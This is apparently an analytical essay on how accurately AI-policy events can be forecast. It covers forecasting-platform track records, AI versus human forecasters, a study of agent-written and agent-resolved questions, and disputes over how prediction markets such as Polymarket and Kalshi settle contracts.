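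In March 2023, Metaculus' track record page gave the community a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.126 on all resolved questions when averaged over the whole time each question was open, but about 0.09 at resolution. On AI questions the average was 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Forecasting 37% every time, the approximate share of AI questions that resolved Yes, would have scored slightly better, at 0.23. Metaculus' own weighted model scored much better on AI, at 0.168, which suggests that some members of the crowd knew more than the crowd's median showed. The AI figures rest on about 50 resolved questions, so a few surprises could change them, and the category covers far more than policy.

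### Market prices

Economists often prefer prediction markets because traders risk something on their opinions. Mellers and colleagues report that in the IARPA tournaments, polls combined with the best methods were often at least as accurate as markets. Those markets were small, and Arb's reviewers attribute part of the difference to thin trading.

More recent evidence favours market prices. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AI systems, takes some of its questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND, and gives forecasters the current price or crowd forecast. By 11 August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of them did worse than the price they had been given, and that none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Anyone who departs from a market price therefore needs a good reason.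 Prices can still be wrong. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a start-up founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months.

Dominus' count pools questions on many subjects, so it doesn't show how accurate prices are on policy. Pooled calibration can look good despite large errors on a rare subject. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade at 20 cents. Of these, 9,900 concern sport and pay out 20% of the time, while the other 100 concern government deadlines and pay out 5% of the time. Overall, 19.85% pay out, so the exchange looks almost perfectly calibrated, although its policy prices are four times what they should be. Grouping all of politics together has the same weakness if most of the contracts concern elections.

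Policy contracts also attract fewer traders. Manifold's *Will the AI compute/training reporting requirements in §4.2*, on whether anyone would challenge part of President Biden's AI order in court, had only three traders. It resolved No, but with so few traders its price was closer to a personal opinion than to a market forecast.

### Elections, votes and delivery

Skill at forecasting elections and parliamentary votes may not carry over to forecasting whether commitments are implemented. Elections have a known date, opinion polls beforehand and a published official count, and parliamentary votes usually appear on an agenda. Implementation has none of these advantages, because the easiest outcome is for nothing to happen, which no one announces.

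Very few AI policy questions can be used to test forecasts. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) opened a year before President Trump revoked Biden's order, and its forecast stood at 89% at the end. will_aldred (2024) asked about a new restriction before 2025 in *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute*. Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023), about limits on how much computing power a person or company may own, resolved No. The table also includes RAND's question on federal legislation and one that Metaculus annulled.

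| Question | Kind of event | Late forecast of Yes | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes an AI regulation law in 2025 | Legislative votes | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| A president revokes or materially amends Biden's order | One person's decision | 89% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The US restricts Chinese developers' cloud access before 2025 | New policy | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| The US limits compute capacity before 2026 | New policy | 0.1%, a year before the deadline | No | Below 0.0001 |
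| The government finds that a model used 10^26 operations in training, before 2026 | Delivery under existing policy | 90% | Annulled | None |

The four scored forecasts average 0.003, but three of them were about a major new restriction or law that did not arrive, and two of those three were made near the deadline. The only question about delivery, Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), was annulled and so produced no score. It relied on companies reporting their training runs to the government, as Biden's order required, and the order's revocation probably explains the annulment. If the question had resolved No, a forecaster at 90% would have scored 0.81.

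A question on when the EU would publish its AI Act was also about delivery, and the crowd's forecast of 16% scored 0.03. One scored question of this type, or even five, is too few to show whether forecasters are good at predicting implementation. Anyone who cites the superforecasters' record in support of such a forecast is relying on results from other subjects.

### The 2023 workshop, checked against events

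In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists for two days to estimate the chances of various AI policies. On average, five or six people answered each question. Metaculus published the median forecasts, but its report warned against treating them as fully authoritative. Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts.

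| Forecast | Median | State in early December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Ordered in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 0.72 or 0.02 |
| The US limits compute capacity by 2027 | 15% | None, as far as is known | 0.02 if that lasts until January |
| Three of the largest AI labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Disputed | 0.25 either way |

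The reporting forecast's score depends heavily on how the question was worded. About six months after the workshop, Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require such reporting. If the question was whether a requirement would be introduced by 2026, the answer is Yes and the forecast scores 0.72. If the requirement had to be in force when 2026 began, the answer is almost certainly No and the forecast scores 0.02. The workshop's summary describes the requirement only as "required reporting". A strict resolver could also question the Yes answer, since Commerce never disclosed which companies had to report.

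Metaculus later asked a clearer version of the question in *If Trump is elected president in 2024* (2025): whether the reporting duty would "remain in place" at the end of 2025. The criteria, reproduced in Manifold's *Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*, required a rule covering all companies training certain models with more than 10^26 operations. The crowd forecast was 15% in November 2025, ten months after the revocation. That seems high, although a duty can outlast the order that created it, as agencies' chief AI officer roles did.

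The 15% forecast for compute limits by 2027 looks reasonable so far. The workshop also forecast a 10% chance of such limits by 2025 without a moderate AI catastrophe and a 30% chance with one. No limits came, so the forecast that applied has a Brier score of 0.01 or 0.09. The three forecasts are consistent only if participants put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2025 at 25% or less. At 25%, the overall chance of limits by 2025 would be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%, the same as their forecast for 2027. Different people answered different questions, so no one had to reconcile the forecasts.

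How the third forecast resolves depends on how one reads the Seoul commitments, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. Their promise to stop above certain risk thresholds is a joint statement about constraining development, but it applies only if those thresholds are crossed, which may never happen. A 50% forecast gets the same score whichever way the question resolves, which is one reason we learn so little from such a forecast on a vague question.

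Two forecasts are too few to show whether the group was well calibrated. Even if both 15% forecasts were exactly right and the events were independent, at least one event would happen 28% of the time.

### The 2026 contest question

Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly forecasting contest on Metaculus, with $10,000 in total prizes for 2026. One of this year's questions is copied on Manifold as *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Under the criteria given there, it resolves Yes only if a law or order made during 2026 places at least one new safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI models. The requirement has to apply because of a model's general capability, so rules for a particular use or audience don't count. Rules on privacy, copyright or federal purchasing don't count either.

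Metaculus' question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had 820 forecasters and stood at 21% in late July. It hasn't resolved and will stay open until 31 December unless something qualifies before then.

The Manifold market's history shows how much depends on the word "requirement". In May a trader switched from No to Yes after news that the White House was studying a system to vet new AI models before release. The trader had used an AI model to recalculate the odds, got 45%, and wrote that the order under study would qualify. But the testing framework in the June order on frontier models was voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people involved had pushed to make it mandatory. The final text states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A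 forecaster who had read only the headline could have counted the order as a Yes, but the criteria point clearly to No.

One reader of the contest's announcement on Astral Codex Ten wrote that their estimates for another question, about a song created by AI, ranged "from like 80% to 5%" depending on how the organisers would judge it. The criteria matter at least as much for this question. The June order would have settled it if the test were an "order about AI safety", but nothing known so far has settled it if the test is a binding requirement.

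Harder cases were possible too. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models. The directive was binding on a private developer, but it was neither a statute nor an executive order. If the June framework had been mandatory, forecasters could have argued over whether a threshold based on a model's hacking ability measures "general capability".

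Another reader complained that many such questions amount to a straight line from the base rate down to zero. That is roughly how a forecast with a deadline should behave when nothing happens. If the 21% of 26 July reflected a constant daily chance over the remaining 158 days, then with 26 days left the chance should be

1 − 0.79^(26/158) ≈ 4%

A forecaster who still gives a 21% chance in December, without new information, would be ignoring four uneventful months. The constant rate is only a starting point, since Congress passes many bills in its last weeks before Christmas.

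### AI forecasters against human ones

AI systems have closed most of the gap with the best human forecasters in about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led the best models on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points in October 2025. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026.

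In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This does not show that they are equally accurate, because noisy data can hide a real difference. A system from Cassi AI was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from markets and forecasting platforms.

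Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison uses superforecasts from a single round in 2024, so AI systems that keep improving are compared with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI systems ("bots") forecast the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score of a team of top bots against ten professional forecasters, where zero means a tie.

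| Season | Bots' average score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last difference is too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten. In the separate Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that build these systems, thinks that language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top humans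 on traditional forecasting questions.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) states that ten experts hired by Metaculus clearly beat OpenAI's model o3, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.1352. But 0.0225 is the experts' median score per question. Their mean over 157 questions was 0.1573, which is worse than o3's score if that is a mean, as Brier scores usually are. The experts' mean has a standard error of 0.0189, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0.12 to 0.19, and the comparison doesn't support a confident ranking either way.

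For commitments, the untested areas matter more than the ranking. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the abilities researchers still need to test. Chained deadlines require such forecasts, such as the chance that the US communications regulator acts if the Commerce Department publishes its list. Some policy questions also lie far in the future. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced through cryptographic checks on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. The 2023 workshop had given 16% to a looser treaty on mutual transparency by 2030. Alexander, who hopes for a treaty to slow AI, was reluctant to accept the low numbers, and no existing score can show whether that reluctance is reasonable.

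### How many questions separate skill from luck

In a short forecasting contest, lucky guessers can outscore skilled forecasters. Suppose 820 people, as many as forecast on the AI safety question, answer ten yes/no questions by tossing a coin. Each has an 11 in 1,024 chance of getting at least nine right, so about nine people will. A skilled person who is right 80% of the time has only a 38% chance of doing as well. With 50 questions, the expected number of coin-tossers who get at least 80% right falls to about 0.01.

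Suppose that each event in a set of policy questions has a 30% chance of happening. Ann always forecasts 30%, and Ben always forecasts 50%. Real forecasters differ much less than Ann and Ben do, so telling them apart takes more questions.

- If the event doesn't happen, Ann scores 0.09 and Ben 0.25, so Ann is ahead by 0.16.
- If it happens, Ann scores 0.49 and Ben 0.25, so Ben is ahead by 0.24.
- On average, Ann is ahead by 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04.

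The average lead equals the square of Ben's error, 0.2². But the lead on a single question varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2 × 0.2 × √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18, more than four times the lead itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the average lead must be about 2.8 times its standard error. The number of questions needed is therefore

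N = (2.8 × 0.183 ÷ 0.04)² ≈ 165

| Ben always says | Ann's average lead | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01 | About 660 |
| 50% | 0.04 | About 165 |
| 60% | 0.09 | About 75 |

Halving the error takes four times as many questions. In this example, it would take about 390 questions to detect a lead of 0.017, which is what superforecasters had in October 2025. The IARPA tournaments posed perhaps 400 to 600 over four years, enough to find people whose errors were 10 to 13 points smaller than others'. The tournaments also made it possible to check whether superforecasters had just been lucky. Lucky people would have fallen back towards the average after selection, but Mellers and others reported in a 2017 paper, which technicalities and colleagues discuss, that superforecasters became more accurate.

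The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about one government rarely are. All three documents due on 11 March 2026 under the order against state AI laws were late, probably for related reasons, so they count as fewer than three independent questions. To measure skill at forecasting implementation, a platform would need to ask about many agencies and several governments. Biden's AI order alone contained 108 requirements with deadlines. If a platform had asked the same question about each, and the outcomes had been independent, it could have distinguished forecasters whose errors differed by about 25 percentage points.

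## An experiment with 1,499 machine-written questions

It can take hundreds of questions to tell skilled policy forecasters from lucky ones, and people write questions slowly. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents, language models that can search the web and carry out several steps on their own, to write and resolve questions. The researchers work at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. Their questions cover world news, not AI policy in particular, but many are about whether an institution will do what it has announced.

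### From a news article to a question

The system started from 2,500 "seeds", pieces of text that give the agents a subject. About 2,000 were news articles, and the other 500 were revenue forecasts for large American companies. Without seeds, language models tend to repeat themselves or suggest topics too broad for a precise question.

An agent read each seed, researched the subject online and proposed up to seven rough questions, for a total of 14,073. In earlier trials without online research, models invented resolution sources and asked about events that could no longer happen, such as a 2025 space mission that had already been postponed to 2026.

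A second agent then rewrote each one with a title, background and exact resolution criteria. Its instructions, which resemble Metaculus' rules for human writers, require that a person be able to find the answer in about ten minutes. Each question also needs a start date, a deadline and a source that is certain to exist when the question resolves. For a vague event, the instructions suggest a narrower stand-in, such as replacing "war" between China and Taiwan with more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours. Ideally, a reasonable forecast would lie between 30% and 70%.

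Three more agents graded each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. Only questions with the top grade on all three passed. Software then grouped similar questions and a language model removed the duplicates, leaving 1,499, about 11% of the candidates. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) similarly cut 1,000 machine-written test questions to 302 by automatic and manual filtering. A later version of their work, *Curating the Future*, reports that training a model on uncurated questions made its forecasts worse.

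The filter still let flawed questions through. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions and accepted 75%. They judged 17% sound but uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise broken, although every one had received the top grade for clarity. (The paper reports 122 accepted questions, but its percentages imply 112.) A model that reads only the criteria may miss problems that emerge later. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested whether four models could predict which markets on the exchange Polymarket traders would later dispute, given the markets' rules. The best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

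The largest group of surviving questions, 337 (22%), concerned regulatory and policy actions. One asked whether Britain's Sentencing Bill would receive Royal Assent by the end of 2025. A question in the group on court cases asked whether the Justice Department would publish both the written guidance and the letter described in the September 2025 order on TikTok. It closely resembles a question about an AI executive order. Because it requires the department to "publish both", a letter sent privately would not count, and neither would publishing only one of the documents.

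### How the questions resolved

The agents wrote the questions around the start of October 2025, and every question had to resolve between 15 October and 31 December. In mid-January, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 436 | 29.1% |
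| No | 1,058 | 70.6% |
| Annulled | 5 | 0.3% |

An expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions, taking 13 minutes on average for each, and disagreed with the machine on four. The machine had resolved one question Yes instead of No, another No instead of Yes, and two that should have been annulled. In all, three of the 100 questions needed annulment, one because the US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the permitted sources did not publish the necessary figures.

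Bosse and colleagues converted these counts to rates with the same correction as Laplace's rule, so 3 of 100 became 4 of 102. They estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulment (range 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the automatic resolver erred on 4.9% (range 1.6% to 9.8%).

They present the first figure as better than Metaculus' historical annulment rate of about 8%. That is plausible, but 8% falls just inside their range, and the comparison may favour the machine-written questions. Those all closed within three months, while many Metaculus questions stay open for years, which gives sources more time to disappear. The automatic resolver also caught few of the bad questions. At a rate of 3.9%, about 58 of the 1,499 needed annulment, but it annulled only five, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none.

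The company later reused the set and cleaned it further. For *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues removed 82 questions because the criteria were ambiguous, the answer might be wrong, or the outcome could be known before the question was asked. The data FutureSearch released contain 385 Yes and 1,027 No answers. If no answers changed in between, the clean-up removed 12% of the Yes questions but only 3% of the No questions. A likely reason is that an outcome people can know in advance is usually an event that has already happened, which makes the answer Yes.

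### Announced plans and the three-month window

Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced it would do something, questions asking whether it would happen within the next three months almost always resolved No. Examples include EU policy deadlines and the ratification of labour agreements between Canada Post and its union. The researchers attribute this to large institutions, especially governmental ones, working on long timelines.

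The paper doesn't give the number of such questions or the share that resolved No, so a forecaster can't take a base rate from it. The pattern is still informative because the agents had instructions to write only uncertain questions, and another agent had checked that good forecasters could disagree about them. The models seem to have overestimated how likely the plans were to happen on time. The models that forecast the whole set made a similar error, giving average probabilities of 37% to 42% when 29% of the questions resolved Yes.

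A No after three months doesn't mean that the institution broke its promise. Suppose, for illustration, that institutions carry out half of their announced plans within a year, and that the chance of delivery stays constant over time. The share delivered in the two and a half months that the study covered would be

1 − 0.5^(2.5/12) ≈ 13%

So 87% of the questions would resolve No, even though institutions would deliver 75% of the plans within two years. A writer who wants to know whether promises are kept at all, not just quickly, should ask the same question with several deadlines. The US budget office did better than this pattern suggests, issuing four of seven AI documents within 30 days of the due date, but the president or Congress had set its deadlines, whereas many announcements come with only a target.

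A question can also resolve No because the event happens before the question's window opens. On 28 September 2025 the Academic Staff Union of Universities in Nigeria gave the government 14 days to meet its demands. One of the machine-written questions asked whether the union would declare a national strike of at least seven days, beginning between 15 October and 31 December. The union carried out the first stage of its threat with a nine-day strike that began on 13 October. The question resolved No because that strike began two days too early and no second strike followed. Anyone could have worked out from the ultimatum that a strike would most likely begin before the window opened.

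Liptay and colleagues used the same case to study how AI forecasters go wrong. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance of a second strike at 72%. It relied on the union president's statement that the next phase would be "total", and its final reasoning left out his remark, at the same press conference, that the union would first meet to decide. The company's best system gave 30%, partly because negotiators had made progress on five of the seven demands. The forecasts' Brier scores were 0.52 and 0.09, respectively. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the agent's weakest forecasts and found serious errors of judgement in 24. One of the main types was misjudging whether leaders would follow through on a stated position.

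A refusal to act can mislead a forecaster in the same way. In October 2025 President Trump cut off diplomatic contact with Venezuela, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year. Trump phoned President Maduro on 21 November, and both men confirmed the call, as FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* recounts.

Answering No to every announced plan would also be a mistake. Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a recycling and reuse bill during 2025 without holding one, and the same agent gave the bill a 30% chance of approval by the end of the year. The house approved it on 29 October, 12 days before Brazil hosted the UN climate summit. The agent had not linked the vote to the summit, but the company's best system had, and it gave 70%. An outside deadline that binds the institution, or would embarrass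 it if missed, is a good reason to raise a forecast. AI policy has such deadlines too, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules just before they would have applied.

A later FutureSearch set of 2,015 yes/no questions, asked in spring 2026, provides some evidence from a second period. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate single model on it, and most of its largest gains over other models came from sceptical forecasts on questions with deadlines. This shows where the models differed, but not how often plans missed their deadlines.

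### Proving that nothing happened

No document proves that an event didn't happen. This hardly matters for a dramatic event, such as a United States attack on Greenland (an example from Bosse and colleagues), because everyone would have heard about it. But an obscure administrative act can take place without any news report, so finding no report is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

How little depends on the chance s that a search would find the event if it had happened. If p is the probability of the event before the search, then after an empty search it is

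p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

The table uses p = 30%, close to the share of Yes answers in the study, and invented values of s.

| If it happened, a search would find it | Chance that it happened, after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 0.4% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% |

In the last row, the search gives the resolver almost no information, and a resolver who answers No will be wrong about a quarter of the time.

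The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. One question asked whether OFAC would add at least five Venezuela-related names to it under either of two executive orders between 15 October and 31 December. To settle it, a resolver has to find every name added in those 78 days, keep the ones added under the two orders, decide which are related to Venezuela, and count them. The Gemini agents treated the lack of search results as a No and got the answer wrong. AI agents generally had trouble with search forms, pages that load content only after a click, and long PDFs, so a database was a poor source for them. Neither order is specific to Venezuela, so deciding which names are "Venezuela-related" also takes judgement. A question about one named person, settled from OFAC's dated notices, would avoid both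 problems.

Another question asked whether the US Transportation Department would list any of its 2025 road-safety grants on its awards pages during the same period. The agents looked in mid-January, so the live website showed only its contents at that time. Gemini found a "last updated" date within the period and answered without checking further, which works only if the date is accurate for the whole page. Depending on its instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 either recognised that it could not verify the answer or found copies that the Wayback Machine, an internet archive, had saved during the period. An archived copy that lists the grants proves a Yes, but copies without them are weaker evidence for a No, because they show the page only on the days when the archive saved it. If someone had saved the page on the closing day, the resolver would not have needed the archive.

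A third example combines both difficulties. It asked whether the EU or Italy would "formalize financing" or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable. A tender appears in a known place, but the parties can formalize financing in a contract that nobody announces. Many questions about AI commitments have this form, including whether an agency has set up a working group or a company has hired an outside reviewer.

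Other AI resolvers make the same mistake. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three older language models identical search results for 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi. The best way of combining their answers was right 83.4% of the time overall and 79.4% on politics. One question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The correct answer was Yes, and the models found estimates that added up to about $825 billion, but all three answered No because none of their sources reported that a bill had become law.

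Treating a lack of reports as No could exaggerate the tendency of questions about announced plans to resolve No, because these questions are often about events that few people report. In the hand-checked sample, one of the two wrong answers was a false Yes and the other a false No. This gives no sign of a large bias, but two errors are too few to rule one out.

### How much carries over to AI policy

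The set has no category for AI, and Bosse and colleagues list AI development as a subject for future work. A random sample of 100 questions would include about 22 on regulatory and policy actions. If one of those had the wrong answer, the true error rate for such questions could be from 1% to 22%. The overall error rate of about 5% is therefore not a reliable estimate for questions about AI policy, where obscure administrative acts are common.

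The period was also unusual because the government shutdown covered the first 29 of its 78 days, which probably changed some answers about US agencies from Yes to No. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the question set covers only this period.

FutureSearch also has an interest in the results. It sells access to its forecaster, and its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) uses questions from the same kind of pipeline to show that the product beats competing models. According to FutureSearch's staff page, Bosse and Mühlbacher both worked at Metaculus, the platform they chose for comparison. The researchers published their instructions to the agents, and outsiders can check individual answers in the released data, but no independent group appears to have repeated the hand check.

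*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes the closest independent system, which was used to build a set of 287 questions, 254 of them written by agents. A second agent checked each agent-written question for ambiguity, as in the earlier study. The two studies are hard to compare because the team dropped questions whose outcome it couldn't establish, so the set has no annulment rate, and because the agents wrote some of the questions when the outcomes were already visible. For questions based on regular statistical releases, the system calculates the threshold from earlier figures by a fixed rule, which keeps the writer from choosing a convenient one. Few AI commitments have a regular series of figures that would allow this.

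### Which answers need a human check

Agreement between models helps decide which answers a person should check. In Kota's test, 97.9% of answers were right when all three models agreed with high average confidence. This covered 47% of the questions, and on the rest the majority was right only about 70% of the time. Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, because models that had been right sometimes switched to a confident wrong answer. Agreement without high confidence is a weaker guide, since the models often made the same mistake.

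At 13 minutes per question, a person would need about 325 hours to check all 1,499 questions, but only 28 hours to check the 131 on which the Gemini agents disagreed. Saving that much time is worth some errors when there are thousands of questions, but there are seldom that many to ask about AI policy. A person could settle one question on each of the 108 requirements with deadlines in President Biden's AI order in about 23 hours, if those questions took no longer than the ones in this study. For a set of that size, it is sensible to have agents draft the questions and search for evidence while a person checks every answer, starting with each No based on a search that found nothing.

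## Disputed settlements on Polymarket and Kalshi

A wrong settlement on a prediction market moves money from one group of traders to another, so the losers have a reason to contest it. The two major exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, handle such disputes differently. Several of their disputes have been about the meaning of words that also appear in AI commitments, such as "agree", "sign" and "law".

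### Who decides

Contracts on both exchanges normally pay $1 if the trader bought the correct answer and nothing otherwise. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, according to Polymarket's documentation. Others then have two hours to challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market settles and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A challenge leads to a second proposal, and if someone challenges that too, holders of UMA, a token issued by a separate cryptocurrency project, decide the outcome. They debate for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours.

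Votes on disputed Polymarket settlements are weighted by the number of tokens each holder commits. Voters on the losing side forfeit some tokens to the winners. Polymarket can publish "additional context" to clarify a market's rules after trading begins, but it cannot change the market's basic intent.

Kalshi is registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, and decides the outcomes of its own contracts. Each contract names an official source, which staff use to settle it. The terms of *SDEBT*, Kalshi's contract on student debt, also let the exchange review an outcome at its sole discretion, and replace the source if it becomes unreliable.

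### One dance, two rulings

Both exchanges had to settle markets on which musicians would "perform" in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B briefly danced and mouthed lyrics on stage without a microphone. The law firm Steptoe puts trading at more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market and over $10 million on Polymarket's.

Polymarket's contract resolved Yes because its rules treated a live appearance as a performance. Kalshi's rulebook excluded dancing or appearing on stage "without singing/playing instruments", which seems to point to No. But Kalshi's staff couldn't tell whether she sang, so they used their discretion to settle at the last price before they paused trading, 74 cents for No and 26 cents for Yes.

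Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi returned all the money to its users. Traders as a group did get their money back, because each pair of contracts still paid out $1, but somebody who had bought Yes at 60 cents got back only 26. One Yes trader complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700. For anyone scoring forecasts, settling at the last price is worse than annulment, because it means scoring the market's forecast against itself.

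Kalshi has also departed from the plain reading of a contract for reasons unrelated to its wording. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that Kalshi users were angry about contracts on Iran's future. One was on when the country's supreme leader would leave office. After he was killed, Kalshi refused to pay the winners because it does not take bets on deaths. A critic argued on their site, Gambling and the Law, that an exchange should have no interest in who wins as long as it follows its rules. According to the newsletter Prediction Desk, Kalshi spent $2.2 million to cover traders' losses.

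The CFTC has since asked the public how exchanges resolve these contracts. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) describes a proposed rule under which weak "settlement integrity" would count against contracts on subjects such as war or gaming. The proposal was still pending in late August.

### A debt market that missed the announcement

Kalshi's student debt contract shows how a careful definition can miss the event. In its filing with the regulator, Kalshi gave the contract the headline "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" and defined "broad-based" forgiveness in the terms. The maximum benefit had to be at least $5,000, income limits were acceptable, and the terms listed real bills that would and would not count.

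On 24 August 2022 President Biden announced that the government would cancel up to $10,000 of student debt for most borrowers below an income limit, and up to $20,000 for some. This probably met the definition of "broad-based". But Kalshi's terms counted only executive orders and bills that had become law, and the plan went through the Education Department. Kalshi e-mailed traders to apologize for the confusion and explain that a presidential memo or a departmental rule would not count, and that the market would stay open until January 2023 and then resolve No.

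The No resolution was correct under the rules, which were public from the start, but traders who relied on the headline still lost money. The No was also a better guide than the announcement to whether borrowers' debts would disappear, because courts blocked the plan and the Supreme Court struck it down in June 2023. That match was accidental, since the contract's writers had asked about the legal instrument, while most readers cared about the debt.

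AI policy, like debt relief, can take many legal forms. In 2026 the US government acted on AI through executive orders, a proposed policy statement, a cybersecurity directive and an export-control directive. A contract that counts only one of these forms can resolve No even if policy changes greatly through another.

### Who votes on Polymarket's disputes

*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had been disputed in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025. It also cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain records, which found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. The analysis also found that at least 60% of active UMA voters were linked to Polymarket accounts, and that in about one in five disputes at least one voter had money on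 the outcome.

Barron's (2026) found far more conflicts of interest. It randomly sampled 50 markets that UMA voters had decided over four months. In 36 of them (72%), some voters had active bets, and all of those voters sided with their bets. Chance alone can't explain the gap between 20% and 72%, because a sample of that size gives a range of roughly 58% to 83%. One possible reason for the gap is that some disputes end at the second proposal, without a vote, so no voter could have a conflict.

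Votes that match the voters' bets do not prove dishonesty. Someone who sincerely thinks the rules call for Yes will buy Yes and vote Yes, and their records will look the same as those of someone who votes to protect a bet.

Polymarket told Barron's that voters must stake tokens and lose some for "incorrect" votes, which discourages them from voting against a verifiable outcome. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said voters' conflicts of interest were too small to matter. A voter known as Scout, whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, argued that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons" without one. Critics such as the investor Nic Carter say Polymarket should settle its own markets. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and promised improvements.

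Penalising incorrect votes is an imperfect defence because, in practice, a vote counts as incorrect if it is in the minority. When the outcome is easy to verify, the minority vote is also the wrong one, since voters expect each other to vote for the truth. But if the wording is vague, the safest vote is the one that the largest holders are likely to cast.

The penalty also deters small voters more than large ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that voting with the minority costs $500 and a voter has $10,000 at stake in the outcome. If their vote raises the chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $10 to them, so they have no reason to risk the penalty. If it raises the chance by 10 points, it is worth $1,000, which is more than the penalty.

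The size of the bets adds to the worry. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that an earlier market, on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, had $242 million in trading volume when all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million. Volume counts a contract each time it changes hands, so less than $242 million was at stake at the end.

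### A "permanent peace deal"

The largest of these disputes concerned a family of Polymarket contracts on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. Orrery's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?* reproduces the rules, which required an agreement to indicate explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, and excluded explicitly temporary agreements. The two countries also had to sign or formally adopt a written text, or both governments had to give "clear public confirmation" that a qualifying agreement had been definitively established.

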